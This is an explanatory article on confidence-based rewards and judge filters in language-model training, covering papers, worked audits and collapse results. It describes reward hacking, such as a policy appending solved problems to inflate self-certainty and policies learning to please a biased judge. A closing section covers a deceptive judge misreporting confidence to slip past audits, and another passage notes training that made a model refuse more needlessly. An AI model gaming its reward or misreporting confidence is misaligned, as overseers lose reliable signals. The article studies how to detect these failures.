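A pipeline without a stronger judge can lower the reward when it is uncertain. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes two kinds of reward model that make this possible. The first outputs a distribution instead of a single score, and its width reflects how much human raters disagree about such answers. The second, a Bayesian reward model, learns a range of plausible values for its own parameters, so its uncertainty grows when it has seen too little data. In both cases, training can subtract a penalty for uncertainty, for example

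$$r = \mu - k\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the expected score, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $k$ the strength of the penalty.

In Pan and colleagues' example, a good short answer scores 8 and a padded one scores 20. If their standard deviations were 1 and 12, the padded answer would still score higher with $k = 0.5$, by 14 to 7.5. It would score lower only if $k$ were above 12/11, or about 1.09. The right penalty depends on how inflated the worst scores are, which nobody knows in advance.

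A penalty also treats an unfamiliar answer as a bad one. This helps against a policy that exploits weaknesses in the reward model, but it also discourages good answers of a new kind. Dropping the judgement is neutral if the program excludes it from the group's average. Recording a reward of 0 for a dropped answer would count it as wrong.

### Filtering preference pairs before training

Some pipelines train the policy in rounds. In each round, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the policy learns with DPO from pairs of better and worse answers. A developer can filter those pairs before the policy trains on them. *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first keeps only pairs whose better answer is in the top half of the ranking and whose worse answer is in the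 bottom half. With six answers, this leaves at most 9 of the 15 possible pairs. The rule saves computation but made almost no difference to the results.

The main filter is a second model, the estimator, which predicts whether the supposedly better answer really is better. It makes ten predictions for each pair with dropout switched on, which means that a random part of the network is inactive each time. If $p_t$ is the prediction on run $t$ and $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no prediction, the uncertainty is

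$$B = H\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t\right) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$$

The program then samples pairs for training, favoring those with a low $B$.

$B$ measures how much the runs disagree, which is different from how doubtful the label is. If half of the predictions are 0.95 and half are 0.05, $B$ is about 0.49. If all ten are 0.5, $B$ is zero, so the filter treats the pair as perfectly reliable even though the predictions give the label only even odds of being right. Ten predictions of 0.05 also give zero, although each one implies that the reward model's ranking is probably wrong. A filter for wrong labels should also use the average prediction.

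The method still helped in the experiments, which used a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model for the general benchmarks and a Qwen2 model of the same size for math.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench (0–10) | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new rounds | 9.1% | 6.79 | 88.5% | 55.8% |
| New rounds without the estimator | 10.8% | 6.52 | 87.1% | 54.7% |
| New rounds with the full method | 13.0% | 7.02 | 88.9% | 56.3% |

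Without the estimator, the new rounds made the models worse on three of the four tests, so most of the filter's value came from preventing that decline. With the filter, math scores rose by less than a point from the starting point. In samples of 200 labelled pairs, the filter also selected fewer wrongly ordered pairs than random sampling or two rules based on the reward scores, with a lead ranging from just over 3% to more than 20%.

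The method also includes a safeguard that partly reverses the label of an unreliable pair. The published formula gives the reversed label a weight of $1/(P+1)$, where $P$ is the probability of sampling that pair. With 1,000 equally reliable pairs, $P$ is 0.001, so the reversed label would get 99.9% of the weight. That would teach the policy to prefer the worse answers, so the experiments presumably used a different formula.

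### When the policy changes

A guarantee from labelled examples covers new cases only if they come from the same source as those examples. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this condition by calibrating their cascade on answers from some chatbots and applying it to answers from others. The cascade still met its target in at least 90% of runs, and at the 85% target it kept 55% of comparisons instead of 63%.

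A policy in training is a harder case because, unlike the other chatbots, it is rewarded for answers this judge prefers. Suppose the judge confidently accepts any answer that cites an invented study, and 2% of the policy's answers do so. If 5% of the other kept judgements are wrong, the overall error rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.9%, and the filter meets a 10% limit. The judge rewards answers with invented studies, so they become more common. Once they make up 20% of answers, the error rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 24%, even though the judge, its confidence and the cut-off have not changed. *SCOPE* lists shifting data and strategic behavior by models among the things that can weaken its guarantee.

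Sending answers unlike the reward model's training data to a stronger judge offers some protection against exploits. It fails if an exploit resembles that data, or if the stronger judge also scores it too highly.

Labelling fresh answers from the current policy and setting the cut-off again renews the guarantee, but each new guarantee could be false. With ten independent renewals at $\delta = 0.1$, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 65%. Keeping that chance to at most 10% means using $\delta = 0.01$ each time, which raises the minimum from 22 error-free examples to 44. Each guarantee still applies only to the policy that wrote the labelled answers, and the next update starts to change that policy.

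## Using confidence as the reward itself

The methods described so far start with an outside judgement of the policy's answer and use confidence to decide how much weight to give that judgement. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, May 2025) removes the outside judgement. Its method, Intuitor, rewards a model only for being certain of what it writes, so training needs questions but no answer key, judge or checker. Calibration rewards such as RLCR instead compare the model's confidence with whether its answer was right.

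When confidence is used to weight an outside reward, a bad weight wastes data, but that reward still determines which answers become more probable. When confidence is the whole reward, the policy learns whatever raises confidence, whether or not the answers are correct.

### Self-certainty and Intuitor

Intuitor's reward is self-certainty, the average distance between the model's next-token probabilities and a uniform distribution, in which all tokens are equally likely. For an answer $o$ to a question $q$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, it is

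$$\text{SC}(o \mid q) = -\frac{1}{|o|\,V}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p(j \mid q, o_{<i})\big)$$

The score is 0 when all tokens are equally likely and has no upper limit, so it can rank answers but isn't the probability that an answer is right.

Because the formula averages over the whole vocabulary, it depends heavily on tokens the model would almost never choose. The toy customer-support assistant from the first section gave its four options probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019, for a self-certainty of 0.60. If the raw score of the last option fell from −1 to −5, self-certainty would rise to 1.58, but the top option's probability would rise only from 0.637 to 0.649. A model can therefore receive much more reward for nearly the same behavior.

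Intuitor trains the policy with GRPO, using self-certainty in place of the usual reward. The policy generates several answers to each question, and those with above-average self-certainty become more probable. Unlike training with an answer key, this reinforces some answers even when all of them are wrong.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved after one pass through 7,500 math problems.

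| Model and test | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MATH-500 | 67.4 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, MATH | 43.6 | 49.4 | 47.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B, MATH | 30.2 | 37.4 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, LiveCodeBench | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LiveCodeBench | 2.6 | 20.0 | 19.0 |

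On math, Intuitor did nearly as well as training with correct answers. It also generalized better to programming in the 3-billion-parameter model, a result Zhao and colleagues stress, but not in the 7-billion-parameter model.

Another version of the 3-billion-parameter model was rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer, and it also reached 63.6% on MATH-500. Training with the correct answers therefore gave no advantage on that test in such a short run (58 updates), so matching its score is less impressive than it sounds.

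### Ranking solutions by confidence in the final answer

Intuitor scores every token of a response, but two other methods score only the tokens of the final answer. The first is RLSF (reinforcement learning from self-feedback), which van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) describe in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*. The model writes ten solutions to a problem, one starting with each of its ten most probable first tokens. A solution's confidence is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, averaged over the final answer. The researchers rank the solutions by confidence, train a reward model on the rankings, and then train the policy with PPO.

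On GSM8K, RLSF raised accuracy from 53.7% to 58.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 85.6% to 88.1% for Gemma 2 2B. Taking the most confident of ten solutions from the models before RLSF training gave 58.5% and 89.2%. RLSF therefore seems to train a model to produce in one attempt roughly the answer that would have been selected from ten. This saves a lot of computation when the model is in use, but it doesn't give the model a new ability.

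van Niekerk and colleagues report better calibration on all tasks, which their own figures don't quite support. Gemma's ECE fell from 0.16 to 0.05 on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but rose slightly on both arithmetic datasets.

The second method, CRew ("Confidence-as-a-Reward"), comes from *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025). It scores a solution by the average probability of its final-answer tokens and needs no training. On RewardMATH, where one of ten solutions is correct, Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct one 27% of the time with this score, 17% when asked whether each solution was right, and 13% when asked to grade them.

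CRew was much less useful for choosing among a model's own answers. On MATH-500, taking the most confident of 16 solutions gave 72.2%, compared with the model's ordinary accuracy of 71.2% and 78.2% for a plain majority vote. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the majority-vote score to 79.2%. The weak result for confidence alone fits the earlier point that a model is nearly certain when it copies an answer from its own reasoning.

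Du and colleagues also trained a model on pairs of right and wrong solutions, choosing the pairs with the largest confidence gaps. This version, CRew-DPO, requires an answer key. Over two rounds of training, the model's score on RewardMATH, which tests how well it judges solutions, rose from 27% to 39%. Its accuracy at solving MATH-500 problems rose from 71.2% to 75.0% in the first round, then fell to 71.4% in the second.

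Du and colleagues' most useful result for data filtering conflicts with the idea of rewarding confidence. They had Qwen2.5-7B write 30 solutions to each problem in the MATH training set, then trained Llama 3 8B on correct solutions with either the highest or the lowest confidence. Training on the low-confidence solutions worked better, whichever of three models calculated the confidence. They suggest that these solutions are more varied, and ICPO's bonus for unlikely correct answers rests on a similar idea. Someone with an answer key should therefore be wary of dropping low-confidence solutions. The result doesn't carry over to unchecked data, where many low-confidence solutions would be wrong.

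### How a 60% error becomes universal

Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia 60% of the time and Canberra 40% of the time. The simplest confidence reward gives 1 to every answer that agrees with the most common one and 0 to the rest. In a group with three Sydney answers and two Canberra answers, the average reward is 0.6. GRPO subtracts this average, so each Sydney answer gets +0.4 and each Canberra answer gets −0.6 before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. With rewards from an answer key, each Sydney answer would get −0.4 and each Canberra answer +0.6.

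He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how far such a reward can move the policy. As with soft labels, the best new policy multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by $e^{1/\beta}$, where 1 is the difference in reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. With $\beta = 1$, four rounds raise Sydney's share from 60% to 80%, 92%, 97% and 99%. Accuracy falls from 40% to 1%, while the average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.99. Each real update covers only part of this distance, but He, Zuo and colleagues prove that the share still approaches 100% as long as the favored answer stays the same and every update makes it more probable.

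The same process helps when the favored answer is right. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right 60% of the time and the other 30 right 40% of the time, its accuracy starts at 54%. Training raises it to 70%, because the model then always gives its favored answer. A majority vote would have achieved the same accuracy without training. Du and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-7B suggest how large the gain could be in practice, since a majority vote raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by seven points.

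The gain also comes with a loss that average accuracy doesn't show. Before training, ten attempts at one of the 30 harder questions would have included a correct answer 99% of the time. After training, they never do, so a later stage of training with an answer key would have no correct answer to reinforce on that question.

In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 25 math problems, one at a time, rewarding low entropy. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training strengthened the answer the model already preferred.

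### Collapse in longer runs

Once a policy always gives the same answer, it can raise its reward only by changing how it writes. Zhao and colleagues found two setups in which this ruined training.

In one experiment, self-certainty was maximized directly, and accuracy rose and then collapsed. Direct optimization adjusts the parameters in whatever way makes the next-token probabilities more uneven, whereas Intuitor treats each score as a fixed number and only changes how probable the sampled answers are. Intuitor can still make a model more certain without making it more accurate, but it does so less directly.

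In the second, a frozen copy of the original model measured the certainty. After about 100 updates, the policy had learned to add a second, already solved problem to each answer. The easy text raised the average certainty, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. When the current policy measured its own certainty, training stayed stable. Zhao and colleagues concluded that a reward that changes with the policy prevents this kind of exploitation.

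Other researchers' longer runs don't support that conclusion. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several Qwen models on the same 7,500 problems with self-certainty and two entropy rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates, then declined and eventually fell below its starting point. The table shows the details of one run with Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500.

| Updates | Right answer, correct format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
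|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The paper gives the last total as 235, but its breakdown adds up to 261. After 20 updates, the model was solving two fewer problems but had learned to put its answers in the required box, so a program that checks only correctly formatted answers would report a gain of 28. Zhang and colleagues also found that words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of approach, became less frequent as training went on.

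He et al. ran the longest tests. They tried five confidence rewards and varied the temperature, batch size, penalty and number of sampled answers. Nearly every setting eventually degraded, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data. The form of the collapse depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole text produced very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability, while the entropy rewards produced repetition. Self-certainty and majority voting declined most slowly and did not collapse during the first pass. Intuitor's published runs were mostly one pass long, so the two studies' results are more consistent than their conclusions suggest.

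A run can also fail much sooner. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), Lu, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor. Between updates 30 and 80, its self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5, while its accuracy on held-out math problems fell from 73% to zero. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct also ended at zero.

Evidence on other model families is limited and inconsistent. For that Llama model, Zhao and colleagues report a gain of 4 points on MATH, but Lu and colleagues found a gain of only 0.3 points on MATH-500, even at the model's best checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues saw little benefit for instruction-tuned models, whose output is already less varied. Models that have been through the usual post-training may therefore gain little from confidence rewards.

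### Selective internal feedback

Lu and colleagues propose selective internal feedback (SIF) to prevent the collapse. They argue that average certainty over all tokens is too easy to raise, because very high certainty on some tokens can offset low certainty on others. When they rewarded only the most certain tenth of each response's tokens, accuracy rose quickly and then fell sharply. Rewarding only the least certain tenth preserved more of the gain.

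SIF replaces the average with two votes:

1. A program sorts a response's tokens by certainty and averages them within ten windows, from the most certain tokens to the least.
2. A response beats another response to the same question if it has the higher average in at least eight windows.
3. It earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise.

The method leaves out responses shorter than 550 tokens and skips groups where every response gets the same reward. The table shows average accuracy on 12 math and science benchmarks. The Intuitor figures come from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, and the SIF figures come from the end of training.

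| Model | Untrained | Intuitor, best | SIF, final | GRPO with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

Using less data doesn't by itself explain SIF's stability. When the researchers dropped responses at random at the same rate as SIF, accuracy fell from a peak of 67.6% to 61.8%, while with SIF it fell only from 73.4% to 72.7%. Giving a reward of 1 to the two most certain responses in each group, without the votes or the filters, raised peak accuracy, but accuracy then collapsed to 6%.

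SIF beat training with correct answers on both Qwen models, which is strange because its reward contains no information about correctness beyond what the model already has. Either the GRPO baseline was weak or part of the benefit comes from something other than the reward, such as which responses the filters remove. Applying the same filters to GRPO with correct answers would help separate these explanations.

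The votes also can't reveal an error that the model is confident in. If the model is more certain throughout the responses that give the answer Sydney, those responses win the window votes and earn the reward. SIF's accuracy on its training questions still fell from 75% midway to 71% at the end. Lu and colleagues tested only small models and ran only 80 updates on unlabelled test questions, whereas He and colleagues' best setting failed after 1,000.

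### Whether the model learns anything new

In defense of confidence rewards, Zhao and colleagues attribute some of these failures to models that lack basic knowledge of the subject and others to poor settings. Lowering the learning rate to a third, for instance, prevented a collapse in Qwen2.5-7B. They also found that random rewards severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B, so Intuitor's gains can't come simply from training. Intuitor may also be useful as preparation for training with correct answers. One pass with Intuitor followed by one with correct answers gave 67.2% on MATH-500, compared with 64.4% for two passes with correct answers, though the difference on GSM8K was only 0.4 points.

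He and colleagues defend a narrower use. Confidence rewards did not cause collapse in their tests with small datasets, so they recommend them for adapting a model to a limited set of unlabelled questions. They also trained a model separately on each of six problems where the answers with the highest reward were mostly wrong, and its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. These were the same two problems whose answers had improved when the model trained on them directly. Its confidence already favoured the right answers to them, so the test shows that sharpening spreads between problems, not that a model learns from its mistakes.

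Lu and colleagues provide the best evidence for something beyond sharpening. After 80 updates with SIF, two small models were more likely to get at least one of eight attempts right on all seven benchmarks tested. Pure sharpening should lower that figure, as in the example with 100 questions, but better formatting could also raise it. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 33% of GSM8K's school problems before training and 76% to 80% after training with any of the methods, including Intuitor. Because it was built for mathematics, the model could probably already solve most of them. Scoring the answers regardless of format, as Zhang and colleagues did, would show how much of the improvement came from better formatting.

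Most of the measured gains therefore seem to come from better use of existing ability. Van Niekerk and colleagues likewise expect RLSF to improve only behavior already present in earlier training data. They add that it may amplify existing biases. In their experiments, training on prompts designed to expose needless refusals made Gemma even more cautious.

*Know When to Explore* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a correctness check alongside the confidence reward. It rewards certainty only on questions the policy usually gets right and penalizes it on harder ones. Methods without such a check still need some labelled questions in practice, because the confidence reward keeps rising even as accuracy falls, and only a comparison with known answers shows when to stop training.

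## Testing a confidence filter before relying on it

Developers also need to compare a filter on a judge's confidence with known answers, ideally before a policy trains on its output. The table lists the checks in the order they would run them. Coverage is the share of judgements that the filter keeps.

| Check | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Label a random sample of judgements independently | The judge is wrong more often than expected |
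| Plot the error rate against coverage | Confidence doesn't separate right judgements from wrong ones |
| Read the errors among the most confident judgements | The judge has a bias that no cut-off removes |
| Compare kept and dropped judgements by topic, difficulty and length | The filter removes hard cases or favors one kind of answer |
| Train with no filter, and with random dropping at the same coverage | The filter loses more in data than it gains in accuracy |
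| During training, track how much rewards vary within each group | The rewards are too similar to rank the answers |
| Evaluate the final policy with a measure the judge didn't supply | The policy has learned to please the judge |
| Repeat the checks as the policy changes | The cut-off is out of date |

### An audit of 1,000 judgements

Suppose a team is training a policy to answer science questions. A judge has compared 50,000 pairs of answers and given a confidence for each verdict, and the team wants to train only on the confident ones. It draws 1,000 comparisons at random, including some that the filter would drop. Experts then pick the better answer in each pair without seeing the judge's verdict or confidence. They disagree with the judge on 190 pairs, an error rate of 19%.

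The team sorts the sample by confidence and splits it into fifths. For each row, the last two columns show the results if the filter keeps that row and every row above it.

| Fifth of the sample | Average confidence | Wrong verdicts | Coverage | Error rate among kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident | 0.99 | 22 of 200 | 20% | 11% |
| Second | 0.97 | 10 of 200 | 40% | 8% |
| Third | 0.91 | 28 of 200 | 60% | 10% |
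| Fourth | 0.80 | 52 of 200 | 80% | 14% |
| Least confident | 0.62 | 78 of 200 | 100% | 19% |

If confidence were useless, the error rate in the last column would be about 19% in every row. With a perfect ranking, it would stay at zero until coverage passed 81%. The team chooses the cut-off with 60% coverage and an estimated error rate of 10%. If the team used the method from *Trust or Escalate* and accepted a 10% chance that the guarantee is wrong, it could guarantee only that the true error rate is below about 12%.

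The filter halves the error rate but discards 20,000 comparisons. On the measure of useful signal used for weighting, the full set scores 0.62², or 0.38, and the filtered set scores 0.6 × 0.8², which is also 0.38. The filter gains nothing by this measure because the discarded verdicts are still right in 270 of 400 cases.

Filtering worked better with a real judge that had the same overall error rate. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, asked GPT-5 which of two short stories was closer to a third, and how confident it was on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators on 81.0% of 100 comparisons, and on 92.8% of the 69 where it reported a 5. It therefore agreed on about 55% of the other 31, hardly better than chance. Dropping those 31 raises the useful signal from 0.38 to 0.51.

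The annotators agreed on only 86% of the comparisons, so some of GPT-5's apparent errors were differences of opinion. A team running an audit should have two people label at least part of the sample to find out how much of the judge's error rate comes from such differences.

### Errors the judge is sure of

In the invented audit, the most confident fifth has 22 errors, compared with 10 in the second fifth. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. Keeping only the top fifth would therefore give a higher error rate (11%) than the team's looser cut-off (10%). Because a model can be as confident in a false answer as in a true one, the confidence scores can't reveal these errors, so someone has to read the outputs to find them.

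The team finds that in 16 of the 22 errors in the top fifth (73%), the judge preferred an answer written by its own model to a better one written by a human expert. Such errors make up 37% of all the judge's errors (70 of 190) and 55% of those that pass the filter (33 of 60). The filter lowers the error rate, but a larger share of the remaining errors push the policy in the same direction.

A judge can make this mistake only where people do better work than its own model, and on some tasks they still do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

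Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured self-preference in eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. If judge $k$ gives the answer from model $j$ the rank $r_k$, where 1 is best, the bias of model $j$ among $J$ judges is

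$$D_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \ne j} r_k - r_j$$

If the other judges rank an answer 4.5 on average and the model that wrote it ranks it 3, the bias is 1.5 places. The average bias was 1.22 places, and all eight models favored their own answers. Writing good answers doesn't by itself raise a model's bias, because every judge ranks the same text. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by 0.09 places.

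These figures show that a model disagrees with other models about its own answers, but they don't show that the model is wrong. A model may use the same standards to write answers and to reward them, and the outside judges have biases too. We need labels from a trusted source, such as the experts in the audit, to show that self-preference causes errors.

Even with such labels, a judge that picks its own bad answer may just be bad at judging that question. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines self-preference as how much more likely a judge is to favor its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior one from another model. In the invented audit, 200 pairs set a human answer against a worse one from the judge's model, and the judge got 70 of them wrong, or 35%. If the judge gets 20% wrong when the team repeats the test with equally poor answers from a comparable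 model, self-preference accounts for 15 of the 35 percentage points. The other 20 reflect errors the judge makes with either model's answers.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of generated text, whose style can influence a judge. The judges showed no self-preference when the source was hidden. But labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whoever had made it. A team should therefore remove such labels, although Ansari and colleagues' results suggest that this won't be enough for written answers.

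Using a different model as the judge may not be enough either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges favor models from their own family and models that behave like them.

The harm also depends on the training method. When all the answers in a GRPO group come from the policy, an equal bonus for each one has no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. But if some answers resemble the judge's own writing more than others, those answers get higher rewards and the policy learns to imitate the judge's style.

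### What the filter leaves out

A filter can also change which questions the policy learns from. The team compares the 600 kept judgements with the full sample:

| | In the sample | Kept | Wrong among kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 500 | 330 (66%) | 31 (9%) |
| Physics | 500 | 270 (54%) | 29 (11%) |
| Easier questions | 500 | 380 (76%) | 22 (6%) |
| Harder questions | 500 | 220 (44%) | 38 (17%) |
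| Shorter answers | 600 | 320 (53%) | 18 (6%) |
| Longer answers | 400 | 280 (70%) | 42 (15%) |

The judge's error rate varies little by topic but a good deal by difficulty. The filter reduces harder questions from half of the data to 37%, and the judge is still wrong on 17% of those that remain. The policy will therefore train less on the questions where it has most to learn, and the feedback it gets on them will be less accurate.

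The judge is overconfident on comparisons with longer answers. It makes more mistakes on them, yet the filter keeps more of them. Ansari and colleagues mention an experiment in which long medical answers kept high scores even when matched with unrelated questions. A separate cut-off for long answers would help. For hard questions, a stricter cut-off would lower the error rate but remove even more of them, so it makes more sense to send the doubtful ones to a stronger judge.

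D K and Hatzel warn that their cut-off probably favors easier comparisons. GPT-5's confident verdicts matched 97% of the annotations made with the highest human confidence, so many of those verdicts may have been on comparisons that people also found easy. They repeated their analysis without the cut-off and found the same trends, which is an easy way to check whether a filter has produced a result.

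A filter can keep hard cases as well as easy ones. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) tested judges on pairs of conversations between a customer and an AI agent. They instructed the agent to perform better in one conversation than in the other on friendliness, clarity or solving the customer's problem, and used the intended difference as the label. They then had two models compare each pair, and dropped the pair if either model disagreed with the label.

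In a human check of 150 of the pairs, the label matched the majority of three annotators 73.3% of the time before filtering, and 84.6% of the time for the 104 pairs that passed both models. The filter does not seem to have removed mainly difficult pairs. That should have made the annotators more confident about the rest, but their average confidence rose only from 1.49 to 1.51 on a scale from 0 to 2.

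However, the filter changed the mix of criteria by keeping 84% of the friendliness pairs but only 52% of the clarity pairs. This shift explains little of the improvement, since agreement is still about 84% when the three criteria have equal weight. But a policy trained on the filtered pairs would learn more about being friendly and less about being clear, and the overall confidence figure would not show this.

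Chang and colleagues reduced this imbalance by generating new conversations for the same task and criterion, up to two more times, when the filter rejected a pair. The final set of 1,000 pairs had 355 for friendliness, 329 for solving the problem and 316 for clarity. A training pipeline could likewise sample new answers to a question instead of dropping it. The new pairs may still be easier to judge than the rejected ones, so resampling balances the topics better than the difficulty.

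The result only partly supports using a confidence filter, because the models in *PADMÉ* rejected labels that differed from their own and didn't use a confidence cut-off. The second model also added almost nothing, since the annotators agreed with the original label on eight of the ten pairs it removed.

### Training against two baselines

The team now trains three policies with DPO, using the same number of updates for each. One learns from all 50,000 comparisons, one from a random 30,000, and one from the 30,000 with the highest confidence. Each policy then answers 1,000 new questions. Both the judge and the experts compare its answers with those of the untrained policy, and the table shows how often they prefer the trained policy's answers.

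| Training data | Preferred by the judge | Preferred by the experts |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 66% | 60% |
| Random 60% | 64% | 57% |
| Most confident 60% | 73% | 59% |

Comparing the filter with random dropping shows whether confidence picks better judgements than chance would. Comparing it with no filter shows whether the better judgements make up for the lost data. A filter can beat random dropping without improving on no filter. In this example, the useful signal was 0.38 with the filter, 0.23 with random dropping, and 0.38 with no filter.

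The filter looks like a clear success in the judge's results, but the experts' results show no such gain. Each expert figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the three policies may be equally good. Only the last column shows that the filter concentrated the judge's strongest preferences, including the one for its own model's answers, and that the policy learned to satisfy them.

Detecting a real difference of two points would take nearly 5,000 questions per policy. It would also take several training runs, since El Mansouri and colleagues' results differed by 3.7 points between two methods they had proved equivalent. If the team can't run a test that large, a smaller one can still rule out a large benefit or harm.

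### When rewards barely vary

High accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't guarantee useful rewards during training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that check an answer to a science question against a list of weighted criteria. Some judges wrote a verdict on each criterion. Others used a probe, trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, to estimate from the model's activations the probability that the answer met each criterion. The reward was the weighted average over the criteria.

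The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against each judge, sampling four answers per question. GPT-4o then scored the policy's answers to 100 new questions on a scale from 0 to 1. The untrained policy scored 0.232. In the table, accuracy is a score from 0 to 1 that weights met and unmet criteria equally. Variation is the average standard deviation within a group of four answers.

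| Judge | Accuracy on fixed answers | Average reward | Variation within groups | Policy's final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.911 | 0.032 | 0.643 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.706 | 0.102 | 0.594 |

The 8B probe was the most accurate judge on fixed answers, but it produced the worst policy of the three. Late in training, it gave almost every answer a perfect reward, although GPT-4o's scores show that many were far from perfect. This is reward saturation, where rewards are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate better answers from worse ones. A confidence cut-off wouldn't have helped, because nearly all of the probe's probabilities must have been close to 1.

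Saturation can amplify noise as well as weaken the signal. Rewards of 0.9990, 0.9995, 0.9995 and 1.0000 have a standard deviation of about 0.00035. Standard GRPO divides by this number, so the four answers get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, the same as they would with rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. If the differences are noise, the policy makes full-sized updates in random directions.

The fixed test could not reveal this problem, because it counts only whether each probability falls on the right side of a threshold. It also used answers from other sources, not from a policy trained to raise the probe's score. A developer can detect saturation without labels by tracking the standard deviation of rewards within groups and the share of groups in which all rewards are nearly equal.

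There is some evidence that saturation caused the poor result, but it is limited. The reward statistics come from only eight groups per judge, and each policy comes from a single training run. The probes used for rewards were also trained on fewer examples than the probes in the fixed test, so the 8B reward probe may have been less accurate than the table indicates. With 100 test questions, the gap between the two probes is probably real, but the gap between the 1.7B probe and the written verdicts could be due to chance.

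### Checking the policy from outside, and checking again

In that study, GPT-4o both supplied the labels for the probes and scored the final policies, so its scores may have favored policies trained with a probe. Xie and colleagues therefore ran two checks on the policy trained with the 1.7B probe that didn't use GPT-4o as the judge. In a blind comparison on 100 questions, members of the research team preferred the trained policy 72 times and the untrained policy 6 times. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, which has an answer key, rose from 33.5% to 38.8% after training.

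These checks show that training improved the policy in ways other than raising its evaluations from GPT-4o. They don't show that the small probe is a better judge than the 8B model, because neither check included a policy trained with another judge. An outside measure has to cover every policy in the comparison, including the baselines.

The audit also has to continue during training. Suppose the team's policy writes new answers for a second round, and the experts label 300 fresh judgements. The old cut-off now keeps 78% of them, up from 60%, and 17% of the kept judgements are wrong, up from 10%. The judge is more confident but less accurate on the judgements that pass the filter, which suggests that the policy is learning to write answers that the judge rates highly.

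Measuring coverage requires no labels, so the team can track it continuously, and a sudden change is a good reason to run a new audit early. Coverage could also stay steady while the policy replaces one kind of confident verdict with another that is more often wrong.

### Misreported confidence

These checks work best if the judge behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. Kadavath and colleagues note that this would fail with a deceptive model, which would undermine honest self-evaluation. Such a judge would report 0.99 for a verdict it internally considers doubtful so that the verdict passes the filter, whereas an ordinary overconfident judge reports 0.99 because its estimate is poor.

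Random sampling offers some protection. If the team draws its sample after the judge has finished, the judge can't treat the audited comparisons differently, and misreported confidence shows up as confident errors whatever the motive. But if one judgement in 1,000 is a deliberate misreport, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. The experts must also recognize that the verdict is wrong, which becomes harder as the answers exceed their knowledge.

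One way a team could help distinguish deception from ordinary error is to give the judge the same comparisons twice and tell it a different confidence cut-off each time. If its confidence in wrong verdicts rises just enough to pass each cut-off, that would be a warning sign of deception. A general shift in confidence would be weaker evidence, since Chae and colleagues found that a simple label can move a judge's scores without any sign of deception.

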